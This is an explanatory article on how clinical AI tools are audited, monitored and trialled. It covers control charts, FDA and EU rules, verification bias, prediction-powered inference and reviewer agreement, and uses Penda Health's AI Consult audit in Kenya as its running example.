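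A cumulative sum chart detects small but persistent faults better than a weekly limit does. Each week, staff subtract an allowance from the number of disagreements and add the result to a running total, which can't fall below zero. Suppose the allowance is 7 and the alarm sounds when the total reaches 8. Four weeks with 9 disagreements each give totals of 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the alarm sounds in the fourth week, although no week reached the weekly limit of 11. FAMOS used a risk-adjusted version, in which the expected value depends on the patients, so that an influx of sicker patients doesn't set off the alarm by itself.

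Control charts detect change from a reference period, so a fault that was present from the start becomes part of the baseline. For example, AI Consult tended to misread "FGC". If it did so from its first day in the Kenyan clinics, and 7.8% of its replies contained harmful advice throughout, a chart centred on 7.8% would never raise an alarm. This limitation is important to the dispute with auditors because establishing whether the baseline is acceptable takes something like a snapshot audit.

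An alarm is also useless if nobody can act on it. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports advice to hospitals from Marcus Schabacker, who runs ECRI, a US nonprofit that works on the safety of medical technology. He said that before introducing a tool, a hospital should settle who has the authority to intervene. The article distinguishes between overriding the tool immediately, suspending it across a whole unit, and deciding that it is safe to bring back. A radiologist on a night shift can ignore one bad output, but may not have the power to switch the software off for everybody else. Schabacker also doubted that a nominal human check offers much protection, because having reviewers glance briefly at an X-ray doesn't show the hospital how often they catch serious errors.

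### Recurring local validation

Recurring local validation is a compromise between a single snapshot audit and continuous monitoring. Each hospital tests the system on its own recent patients before relying on it, then repeats the test at set intervals and after major changes. Each round uses a fixed sample and careful labels, so it keeps most of the advantages of a snapshot audit, but its result is valid only for a limited time.

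The AHA, which represents American hospitals, made a similar suggestion in a December 2025 letter to the FDA. It proposed that the agency could require manufacturers to do anything from periodic revalidation to ongoing surveillance, depending on the device's risk. But the AHA wants manufacturers to do the work, while local validation needs data from each hospital. A product could pass the manufacturer's revalidation on pooled data and still fail at one hospital with an unusual scanner.

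In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* treats audits as part of monitoring. Its appendices include questions for hospitals to ask their supplier about surveillance, and a case study of an audit of software that detects pneumothorax (collapsed lung).

The interval between tests determines how long a fault can last. If a hospital tests every three months and needs another month to label the cases, a fault that begins at a random moment lasts two and a half months on average and four at most, assuming the next test catches it.

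Detecting a change in the rate of harmful advice between audit rounds requires a large sample. Suppose 8% of a system's advice was harmful in the first round, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 12%. At the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 880 labelled cases in each round. To detect a rise to 10%, it needs about 3,200. A quarterly test of 100 cases would usually miss either rise.

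Recurring validation is probably the most sensible default for systems that give written advice, because no routine document contains the right answer. Labels for software like the embolism detector take almost no effort to obtain, so there is little reason to wait three months.

### What regulators ask for in late 2026

The FDA has not yet decided how companies should monitor generative AI. According to MedTech Dive, it has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them a generative AI device. On 18 August 2026 the agency published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that invites comments and expressly does not set out policy.

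Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists several ways to check a device after it goes on sale. A manufacturer could periodically rerun its benchmark tests, have clinicians review a sample of outputs at intervals, or monitor for drift and declining performance. The sample review is essentially a repeated snapshot audit.

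The paper is similarly flexible about how a device is evaluated before it goes on sale. The options include retrospective evaluation on real patients' data, silent trials (which the FDA calls "shadow deployment"), adjudication by clinicians and prospective studies. The FDA emphasises that a prospective study may not be necessary in every case, so it has not sided with those who insist on trials.

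The agency also asks whether it should sometimes accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), a specialist in device regulation, notes in the commentary *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. Lenz adds that the ideas for controls after sale may require new legal powers. A practical objection is that the trade would rely more on live monitoring, for which there is still little evidence, and less on testing before any patient is exposed.

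RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a society of regulatory professionals, reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. Much of the disagreement is about who should do the work. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the FDA to scale its requirements to each device's risk, develop evaluation standards with industry, and give examples of when a silent trial would count as reliable evidence.

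The same groups had already split in much the same way over the FDA's 2025 request, which covered AI devices in general. MedTech Dive reports that AdvaMed, an industry group, opposed new monitoring requirements, arguing that existing quality rules were enough. Another trade group, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, said that locked models, which don't change by themselves, may carry lower risk and may not need monitoring after sale. Supporters of monitoring argue the opposite, that a locked model can lose accuracy because the patients and equipment around it change.

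Hospitals replied that they wanted monitoring but that many, especially rural ones, lacked the staff to do it. The AHA also suggested that the FDA concentrate on devices that diagnose or treat disease rather than on clinical decision support. If the agency followed that advice, tools like AI Consult would get less scrutiny than most. Patients asked for measures that neither auditors nor manufacturers usually collect. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, wrote that people experience a malfunctioning device as extra visits, extra tests and confusion about why their care has changed.

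Schabacker announced on 18 November 2026 that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real-world use, and that ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part. He gave no timetable. ECRI has also extended its network for reporting problems with medical devices to cover AI, and has begun to receive reports. Incident reports are a useful supplement to monitoring, but they include only the failures that somebody notices and reports.

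The European Union's AI Act goes further. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime, but this duty doesn't apply yet. The *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

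### The case for randomised trials

Advocates of randomised trials think auditors and monitors both measure the wrong thing, because even a perfectly accurate alert doesn't help patients if the doctor already knew, the doctor ignores it, or no treatment would have changed the outcome.

The central argument for randomised trials is that the system's effect on a patient can't be calculated from that patient's record. Statisticians write *Y*(1) for the patient's outcome if the clinician has the system and *Y*(0) for the same patient's outcome if the clinician doesn't. The effect is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), but each patient is treated only once, so every record contains only one of the two outcomes. Longer or more frequent record-keeping doesn't supply the other, so the argument applies to monitoring as much as to audits.

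Comparing patients whose clinicians used the system with those whose clinicians didn't can give the wrong answer, because clinicians may consult it mostly about hard cases. Even if the system reduced every patient's risk of treatment failure by a quarter, treatment could still fail more often among the patients whose clinicians used it.

| Treatment failures | Clinician used the tool | Clinician did not |
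|---|---|---|
| Hard cases | 36 of 400 (9%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| Easy cases | 3 of 100 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| All cases | 39 of 500 (7.8%) | 28 of 500 (5.6%) |

The tool helps in both hard and easy cases, but overall it appears to make patients worse. An analyst could correct this by comparing hard cases only with hard cases, if the records show which cases were hard. Often they don't, because a clinician may consult the tool about a patient who just looks ill. Random allocation avoids the problem. If a coin toss decided who got the tool, each group would have about 250 hard and 250 easy cases, and the failure rates would be about 6% with the tool and 8% without it.

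Trials of this kind are very rare. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025.

| | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| Had a peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
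| Evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Most of the studies (62%) were observational, with small, homogeneous groups of patients. Lunde blames this on financial incentives, the logistical difficulty of running trials at several hospitals, and the FDA's reliance on predicates, which lets a company win clearance by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Other countries often treat FDA clearance as sufficient, so poorer countries may receive tools that nobody has tested on patients like theirs.

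The figure of three is probably somewhat too low, since the search may have missed trials in other registries or papers that don't name the product. The search also included devices for which a mortality trial would make little sense, such as software that only measures an organ on a scan. Neither limitation changes the conclusion that few devices have had such an evaluation. Even if the search had missed nine in ten evaluations, fewer than 3% of the devices would have had one.

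Lunde wants regulators to require "demonstrated, durable, and equitable benefit to patients." The requirement that benefit be durable lends some support to the case for monitoring, because a trial also tests one version of a system on the patients of one period.

### How defenders of audits reply

The usual objection to continuous monitoring is that labels cost money. The embolism system gets its labels from reports that radiologists write anyway, but experts have to review written advice. The clinician's final note can't serve as the label, because the advice may have influenced it. The Kenyan audit needed 30 doctors to review 1,469 consultations. To detect a rise in harmful advice from 8% one month to 12% the next, a clinic would need about 880 reviews a month, or more than 10,000 a year, for as long as it used the tool.

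This reply is strong where labels require expert judgement but weak elsewhere. It also doesn't rule out simple checks between audits. A clinic could count how often its tool recommends antibiotics, which doesn't require a doctor to read the tool's responses, and order an audit if the number jumped.

Defenders also object that giving a monitoring programme permanent access to patients' data puts their privacy at risk. Each new connection is another place where data could leak, and patients who would accept a single study may not accept permanent surveillance of their records.

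Engineers can considerably reduce the loss of privacy from monitoring. FAMOS is a federated system, so each hospital processes its own data locally. A hospital can also run an open-source model such as Llama on its own computers, so that radiology reports need not go to an outside company. However, some loss of privacy is unavoidable if monitoring is to help the patients it covers, because when an alert reveals a missed clot in the lungs, somebody has to identify the patient.

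The main complaint against trials is that they are too slow. In the Kenyan trial, treatment failed in about 2% of patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5%, a simple trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group, and more if it randomised clinics or clinicians instead of patients. The company that supplies the language model may replace it before researchers can recruit that many patients, follow them up and publish the result.

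The complaint is fair, but audits are not necessarily much faster. The Kenyan audit covered consultations from mid-2024, and its results appeared in 2026, the same year as the results of the trial of the tool's successor. Recruitment is not always the obstacle, either. At the consultation rate during the audit period, Penda's clinics could enrol 21,600 people in less than four weeks if every patient were eligible and agreed to take part. A hospital with 1,000 suitable patients a year would need more than two decades to enrol that many.

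## Which records are sampled and which are labelled

Doctors in the Kenyan audit read the records of 1,469 consultations, but clinicians had used AI Consult in 36,670. Any figure for the whole period therefore depends on how the auditors chose the 1,469. In many audits, experts label only some of the cases, so the auditors must also choose which ones to label. If they choose those cases badly, a system that misses one patient in five can appear to miss almost none.

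### Random, stratified and output-triggered samples

In a simple random sample, every case in the snapshot has the same chance of selection. The share of harmful outputs in the sample is then an unbiased estimate of the share in the snapshot, and auditors can calculate how far off it might be by chance.

To draw a stratified sample, auditors divide the cases into groups and sample at random within each group. Agweyu and colleagues used five age groups and took the same fraction of each. This preserved the age mix, but only 14 of the 1,469 patients were 60 or older. None of the 14 received harmful advice, but the 95% interval for the rate of harmful advice runs from 0% to 23%, so the true rate for older patients could be anywhere from zero to three times the average. Estimating it to within three percentage points would take about 300 older patients, probably more than the eligible consultations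 included. When a small group has enough cases, auditors can sample a larger fraction of it and give each of those cases less weight in the overall figure.

Output-triggered sampling means choosing cases by what the system produced, for instance by reviewing every alert. The embolism monitoring described earlier worked roughly like this, since radiologists reviewed only the scans where the detector and the report disagreed. Output-triggered sampling is an efficient way to find false alarms and estimate PPV, but it can't measure sensitivity, because a patient the system missed has no alert to review.

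Even a random sample represents only the list it was drawn from. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda Health's introduction of the second version of AI Consult in early 2025. The researchers randomly sampled 5,666 visits for doctors to rate, but 22% of eligible visits were not on the list because those patients had not agreed to Penda's general consent form. If those patients differed from the others, a larger sample would not have corrected for the difference.

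### When clinicians decide which cases get logged

In 41,696 of the 78,366 consultations during the audit period, no clinician pressed the AI Consult button, so there is no advice to review.

Suppose 7.8% of the replies were harmful in all 36,670 consultations where clinicians used the tool, whichever prompt they chose. If Penda had run the tool in every consultation, the overall rate could have been as low as 3.7% (if none of the extra replies were harmful) or as high as 57% (if all of them were). Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range from the logs requires an assumption about why clinicians used the tool when they did. The tool might do better in the remaining consultations if clinicians saved it for difficult patients, or worse if they used it when they had time to write full notes, because the model receives only the notes.

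Auditors can partly check whether selective use matters by comparing clinics. By September 2024, use of the tool ranged from 40.7% of consultations at one clinic to 80.6% at another. If the rate of harmful advice was similar at low-use and high-use clinics, selective use would be less of a worry, although clinics also differ in other ways.

A better solution is to generate an output for every case. The second version of AI Consult ran automatically, and Korom and colleagues report that Penda also silently logged the tool's responses for clinicians who didn't have access to it. Auditors could draw a random sample from those logs that doesn't depend on who chose to ask for advice.

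### How selective labelling hides misses

Suppose a system has assessed 10,000 cases, of which 500 have the condition. It flags 400 of those 500 and 600 of the other cases. Its true sensitivity is 400/500, or 80%.

The auditors don't know this yet. They have experts label all 1,000 flagged cases, because those seem the most important, and a random 2% of the 9,000 unflagged ones. On average, they would get the following results.

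| | All cases: condition | All cases: no condition | Labelled: condition | Labelled: no condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 600 | 400 | 600 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,900 | 2 | 178 |

If the auditors calculate sensitivity from the labelled cases alone, they get 400/402, or 99.5%. The system missed 100 patients, but 98 of them are among the cases nobody labelled. The specificity they calculate is too low, at 178/778, or 23%, when it is really 8,900/9,500, or 94%. The PPV of 40% is still correct because it depends only on flagged cases.

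This is known as partial verification bias, which Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, describe as a frequent problem in studies of diagnostic tests. The standard remedy is to weight each labelled case by the inverse of its probability of being labelled. That probability was 1 for flagged cases and 0.02 for unflagged cases, so each labelled flagged case counts once and each labelled unflagged case counts 50 times. The two misses become 100, and sensitivity becomes 400/(400 + 100), or 80%. The same weights restore specificity to 94%.

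*Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* describes another way to get the same answer, devised by the statisticians Begg and Greenes. Of the 180 labelled cases that the system had not flagged, 2 had the condition. Applying that proportion to the 8,820 unlabelled cases gives 98 expected misses, and adding the 2 known misses makes 100.

Both corrections assume that, among cases with the same output, those with labels are as likely to have the condition as those without. A random draw guarantees this on average, but a hospital that uses whatever labels it already has may get estimates that are far off. Suppose the 180 labelled cases were patients who came back because they were still ill, and 60 of them had the condition. Multiplying by 50 would give an estimate of 3,000 misses, 30 times the true number, and a sensitivity of 12%.

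Sometimes the records show why some patients got a definitive test and others didn't. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the Begg and Greenes method to a study in which the results of three screening tests could affect who got the definitive test. If a hospital's decision to test depended on both the software's alert and whether a blood test was abnormal, analysts would need to apply the correction separately to each combination of the two.

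### What two misses can tell you

The corrected figure of 80% is right on average, but it depends on only two records. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* works through a much easier case, in which 109 of 111 patients with a given pair of test results had been verified. Each of the 109 counts as 1.02 patients, so one more or fewer hardly changes the estimate. With a weight of 50, finding one more miss adds 50 patients to the estimate.

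If the auditors drew their 180 unflagged cases again and again, they would get a wide range of answers.

| Misses found among the 180 | How often this would happen | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 100% |
| 1 | 27% | 89% |
| 2 | 27% | 80% |
| 3 | 18% | 73% |
| 4 | 9% | 67% |
| 5 or more | 5% | 62% or lower |

About one in eight audits would find no misses and report perfect sensitivity, even after the correction. An audit that found two misses should report a 95% interval of roughly 53% to 97%, which is too wide for most decisions.

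The auditors can estimate sensitivity much more precisely with the same 1,180 labels if they label 300 flagged cases and 880 unflagged ones, both chosen at random. They can then expect to find about ten misses, each with a weight of about 10, and the standard error of the sensitivity falls from about 11 percentage points to 5. The standard error of the PPV rises to about 2 points, which is a small loss by comparison. Labelling every alert is usually a waste if the aim is to learn what the system misses.

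### How many records are enough

For a rate *p* estimated from *n* records, the 95% interval extends on either side by about

1.96 × √(*D* × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *D* is the design effect, the variance divided by that of a simple random sample of the same size. It is above 1 when records in the same cluster resemble each other, such as those of one clinician's patients or those scored by one reviewer. With *m* records in each cluster and a correlation of ρ between records in the same cluster, *D* = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. The Kenyan audit had 30 reviewers with about 50 records each, so a correlation of 0.02 would roughly double the variance.

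Agweyu and colleagues state that 1,500 records are enough to estimate a rate as low as 2% to within one percentage point at a design effect of 2. This is correct, since 1.96 × √(2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 1,500) = 0.010. But that margin is large for a 2% rate, because the interval would run from 1% to 3%, and a tool at the upper end would be three times as dangerous as one at the lower end.

The auditors allowed for a design effect when they planned the study but not when they reported it. Their published intervals are exact binomial intervals, which treat the 1,469 records as independent. With the planned design effect of 2, the interval for harmful advice would be about 5.9% to 9.8% instead of 6.5% to 9.3%. The true design effect may differ from 2, and the auditors could have estimated it from how much the rates varied between reviewers and between clinics.

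### When reviewers find nothing

Penda had checked the first version of AI Consult before the audit. Korom and colleagues report that its quality team reviewed 100 randomly selected cases soon after the tool's introduction. One case had too little documentation to analyse, and the team judged none of AI Consult's replies in the other 99 unsafe.

A sample can contain no events even when the true rate is above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no events in *n* independent records is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is close to 3/*n* for large *n* (the rule of three). Penda's check found no unsafe replies among 99, which gives a limit of 3%, so the result was compatible with a true rate as high as one unsafe reply in 33.

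Chance can't explain the difference from the later audit's 7.8%, because at that rate the probability of finding none in 99 would be about 1 in 3,000. Penda's team probably set a higher bar for calling a reply unsafe, or the early replies may have been different. If the team counted only what the auditors later called major safety concerns, which affected 2.5% of replies, the probability of finding none was about 8%.

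The rule of three also limits what a larger audit can rule out. If reviewers find no events of some kind in 1,469 records, the true rate could still be as high as 3/1,469, or about 1 in 490, which would mean about 75 events over 36,670 uses. With a design effect of 2, the limit would be about 1 in 245, or 150 events. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, auditors would need about 30,000 records with no events.

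Penda's team looked for actual harm to patients only in the 115 cases where reviewers had judged the advice potentially harmful. They found none, but harm could still have occurred in up to 2.6% of such cases. The limit of 1 in 490 consultations applies to actual harm only if none of the other 1,354 replies hurt anyone. Labelling only the flagged cases creates the same problem. Advice that a reviewer wrongly considered safe could have injured a patient without anyone checking.

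### Why 7.8% and 4.2% are not comparable

In the later randomised trial, Agweyu and colleagues had experts rate 1,000 outputs associated with red alerts, the most serious warnings in the second version of AI Consult. They rated 31 as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 as unsafe and inappropriate, 4.2% in total. Compared with the audit's 7.8%, this makes it look as though Penda had nearly halved the rate of bad advice.

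The most important difference is how the outputs were chosen for each sample. The second version shows red for a critical problem in the clinician's notes, yellow for a minor one and green for none. If it misses a dangerous prescription, it shows green, so a sample of red alerts can't include that mistake. In the audit, omitting an important possible diagnosis was one of the most common faults. Red alerts can also be easy to get right. Korom and colleagues explain that Penda wrote the prompt so that missing vital signs would trigger a red alert, and advice to take a patient's temperature is rarely dangerous.

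If a third of the new version's outputs were red, and 4.2% of those and 9.6% of the rest were unsafe, the overall unsafe rate would still be 7.8%. The share of red outputs can also change without any change to the software. During the 2025 rollout, the share of visits that started with a red output fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, apparently because they learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered red outputs.

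The trial also counted outputs, while the audit counted consultations and considered only the first reply in each. The difference matters because the second version runs several times per visit. Korom and colleagues mention more than 8,000 model calls a day at a company with just over 1,000 daily visits. If 1% of outputs were unsafe and errors were independent, nearly 8% of visits with eight outputs would include at least one unsafe output.

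The rating scales differed too. Experts in the trial could rate an output "mostly safe and appropriate", and did so 424 times. The audit's 115 harmful replies included 78 that raised only minor concerns. If the trial's experts would have rated those 78 mostly safe, the comparable figure for the old version would be 2.5%, and the new version would look worse than the old one. The trial also used six family physicians with at least ten years' experience, while the audit used 30 doctors. The article does not include how the 1,000 outputs were chosen.

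These figures are not evidence that Penda improved the tool, though it may well have. A fair comparison would need a random sample of all outputs from each version, rated by the same doctors on the same scale.

### Combining human and machine labels

All these problems would be smaller if experts could label more cases. A language model can label every case cheaply but makes mistakes of its own. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses a small number of human labels to correct a large number of machine labels:

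estimate = (average machine label over all *N* cases) + (average of human label minus machine label over the *n* cases with both)

Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the formula is identical to an estimator that survey statisticians published in the 1970s. Their version suits a snapshot particularly well because it treats the *N* cases as a closed population, so the average machine label is known exactly and only the correction is uncertain.

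Suppose a snapshot contains 30,000 replies. Experts label a random 1,500 and judge 8.4% harmful. A model labels all 30,000 and flags 10.1% as harmful. Among the 1,500 that the experts read, it flags 10.9%. The PPI estimate is 10.1% + (8.4% − 10.9%), or 7.6%. This is lower than the experts' 8.4% because their sample happened to contain a larger share of replies flagged by the model than the whole snapshot did.

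If the machine labels are poor, this adjustment adds more noise than it removes. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the adjustment by a factor λ, chosen to minimise the variance of the estimate. With λ = 0.5, the estimate would be 8.4% + 0.5 × (10.1% − 10.9%), or 8.0%. With λ = 0, it would be the experts' 8.4%.

When experts label only a small fraction of the cases, plain PPI beats human labels alone only if the variance of the machine labels is less than twice their covariance with the human labels (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*). This condition is hard to meet when harm is rare. Suppose that 7.8% of replies are harmful, and the model catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Plain PPI then reduces the variance by only 4%, and if the model wrongly flags 6%, plain PPI does worse than human labels alone. With 5% wrongly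 flagged, PPI++ cuts the variance by about a third, as if the experts had labelled 2,200 replies instead of 1,500.

The model in this example agrees with the experts on 93% of replies, but a model that never flagged anything would agree on 92%. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the savings depend on the correlation between machine and human labels, and that high agreement guarantees very little. With 93% agreement and a true rate of 7.8%, an estimate from the uncorrected machine labels could be anywhere from 0.8% to 14.8%.

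They also proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger reductions occurred only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. Snapshot audits may often meet this condition, because a much better model than the one under audit may be available as a judge by the time the auditors start work.

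PPI still needs a good sample. Song and colleagues list its main assumptions, including that the labelled cases are a random subset of the whole and that nobody used them to train the judge. If experts label the cases most likely to have gone wrong, for reasons missing from the data, then PPI is biased, and so is an analysis of the human labels alone.

Mozer warns against applying one pooled correction to both groups in a comparison. Suppose a judge overstates the rate of harm by 2 percentage points for an old version of a tool and by 5 for a new one. After a pooled correction, the new version would still look 3 points worse relative to the old one than it should, however many labels the auditors collected. They need to estimate the correction separately for each version.

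Auditors who plan to use PPI can calculate how many human labels they need. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for a fixed number of machine-labelled cases, as in a snapshot. When the machine labels carry no information, the formulas reduce to the ordinary ones, and auditors need as many human labels as they would without PPI.

Machine labels can also help auditors decide which cases to send to experts. In the 10,000-case example, suppose a second model searches the 9,000 unflagged cases and picks out 500 suspicious ones, which contain 80 of the 100 misses. If experts label 55 of the suspicious cases and 125 of the others, again chosen at random, the standard error of the sensitivity falls from 11 percentage points to 7 with no extra labels. Experts must still label some of the unsuspicious cases, because weighting cannot correct for a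 group that had no chance of selection.

*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this idea for monitoring medical AI. The method chooses which of several models to consult about each case, then requests a human label with a probability proportional to the remaining uncertainty. It weights each human correction by the inverse of that probability, as in the remedy for verification bias. On simulated data and three healthcare monitoring tasks, its confidence intervals were 10% to 40% narrower than those of a similar method with one model, but only for budgets at which the choice of model made a difference.

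## How far expert reviewers can supply the right answer

A good sample is no help if the doctors label it wrongly. Two competent doctors can read the same record and disagree, and both can miss something that was obvious to whoever was in the room with the patient. The calculations so far have mostly treated the doctors' labels as correct.

### How a panel reaches a verdict

Adjudication begins with a rubric, a written list of questions with fixed answers to choose from. The choice of questions strongly affects the result. For *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical care physicians reviewed a language model's advice about breathing support in 20 cases. They found that 95% of the recommendations matched published guidelines, but agreed with only 65%.

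Expert reviewers can supply the right answer when a question has one. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, give the example of a note that should tell a patient to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. The instruction is either there or missing, so if two reviewers disagree, one of them is wrong and a third can settle it. Whether a note is complete enough is a matter of judgement, and Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues want auditors to preserve and report disagreement about it. Harm is also closer to a matter of judgement. In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, a study of AI answers about bone stress injuries, reviewers agreed less about harm than about anything else they rated.

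Reviewers then train on cases that someone else has already scored. In the Kenyan audit, the four authors who had scored the 30 practice records met to agree on a reference answer to each question. Agweyu and colleagues allowed the new reviewers some leeway under what they call the ±1 rule. If the agreed answer was "yes, with some gaps", a reviewer could choose "yes, strong and well-reasoned" but neither version of "no". On the severity of harm, "severe" and "life-threatening" counted as one step apart, but a reviewer could not choose low risk when the agreed answer was severe risk, or the reverse. Plain yes-or-no questions had no leeway. To pass, a doctor could be one step away from the agreed answer on up to half the questions and never two steps away.

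All 30 doctors passed, but the exercise was probably too small to test how they judged harm. If the practice records were typical, only two or three contained potentially harmful advice, and there was nearly an even chance that none contained a major safety concern. A better practice set would include many more harmful cases than a random sample would.

This may be why one reviewer could pass the test and then report 10 of the audit's 37 major safety concerns. If that doctor read an equal share of the records, about 49, the doctor reported a major concern in about 20% of them, compared with 1.9% for the other 29 reviewers. Luck can't plausibly explain a tenfold difference. The doctor may have been too strict, or the others may have missed things. If everyone had judged like this doctor, the audit's overall rate would also have been about 20%. The auditors later found that many of the 37 concerns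 were judgement calls, which suggests that the true rate is closer to 1.9%.

A second reader would have caught some of this, but the Kenyan panel had second readers for only a tenth of the records. A single doctor's opinion was final for the rest. The second readers didn't see the first reader's scores, and the rules barred reviewers from discussing cases. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* gives a rough idea of the value of a second opinion. Physicians working alone answered 22 of 30 test questions correctly. Pairs of physicians, with an adjudicator to settle disagreements, answered 55 of 60 correctly. The questions were different, so some of the gap may be chance.

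Having two doctors read every record doubles the reviewing work. It takes less work if the second doctor reads only the records that the first one flagged, plus a random sample of the rest to look for misses. Third readers need to see a random sample of the cases on which the first two agreed, as well as the disagreements, as Abou Mrad and colleagues point out, because any error that both made would otherwise go unnoticed.

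Disagreements between experts are often clinically unimportant. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two experts wrote answers to 500 questions about cancer patients' records and directly agreed on 326. Of the disagreements that went to adjudication, 39% were between interchangeable answers, 36% were clinically insignificant, and 8% were clinically significant. In a second set of records, the researchers excluded 11% of the questions after adjudication. Auditors who exclude cases this way should report how many, since a system is probably most likely to fail on the cases that experts can't settle.

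Finally, reviewers should commit to their own answer before they see the AI's output, as the radiologists in the Moscow CT study did. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy. When reviewers rate written advice, which they have to read, they can first write down what they would have done.

### Agreement when harm is rare

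Suppose two doctors read the same 100 records and each marks 6 as harmful.

| | Second doctor: harmful | Second doctor: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor: harmful | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| First doctor: harmless | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

They agree on 92 records, which sounds impressive. But two doctors who picked 6 records each at random would agree on about 89. Cohen's kappa measures how much better than chance the agreement is:

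κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.92, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.887. Kappa is therefore 0.29, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If each doctor had marked 50 records as harmful and still agreed on 92, kappa would have been 0.84.

Researchers call this the kappa paradox, and it is common in medical AI. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two physicians gave identical scores 83% to 87% of the time, but kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18 because nearly all their scores were favourable. Some researchers instead report Gwet's AC1, which calculates chance agreement as 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share marked harmful. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) reports AC1 because kappa was slightly below zero despite substantial raw agreement. For the table above, AC1 is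 0.91.

Calling the low kappa a paradox makes it too easy to dismiss. The two doctors agreed on only 2 of the 10 records that either considered harmful. If the audit is meant to find harmful advice, 0.29 describes their performance more fairly than 0.91. The best solution is to publish all four numbers in the table, as Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend for yes-or-no criteria.

The Kenyan auditors calculated kappa for their yes-or-no questions and put the results in a supplementary table. In the article they say only that "some variability persisted" despite the training. The kappa for harm can't be precise, whatever its value, because a tenth of the sample is only 147 records, and at a rate of 7.8% each reader would mark about 11 of them as harmful. A kappa of 0.29 from 147 records would have a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 0.6.

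Selecting reviewers more strictly might not raise agreement much. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether chatbot answers met written criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Differences in how lenient each physician was explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and the choice of criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the specific case and how the individual physician reacted to it. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. One strict doctor had a much larger effect in Kenya because major safety concerns were so rare.

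In the same analysis, missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that reviewers would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Fuller records should therefore help reviewers agree, but only slightly, because missing context explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

### How reviewer error distorts a low rate

Disagreement shows that somebody is wrong, but an auditor also needs to know what the errors do to the result. Suppose reviewers detect harmful replies with sensitivity *Se* and specificity *Sp*. If the true rate of harm is π, the rate they report is

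*p* = *Se*·π + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − π)

Solving for the true rate gives π = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1). The table applies this formula to the Kenyan audit's 7.8%, using invented figures for the reviewers' accuracy.

| | Specificity 100% | Specificity 97% | Specificity 93% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 80% | 9.8% | 6.2% | 1.1% |
| Sensitivity 60% | 13.0% | 8.4% | 1.5% |

Because harmless replies far outnumber harmful ones, a small loss of specificity causes far more error than a large loss of sensitivity. If the Kenyan doctors had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 93%, only about 13 of the 115 replies they flagged would really have been harmful.

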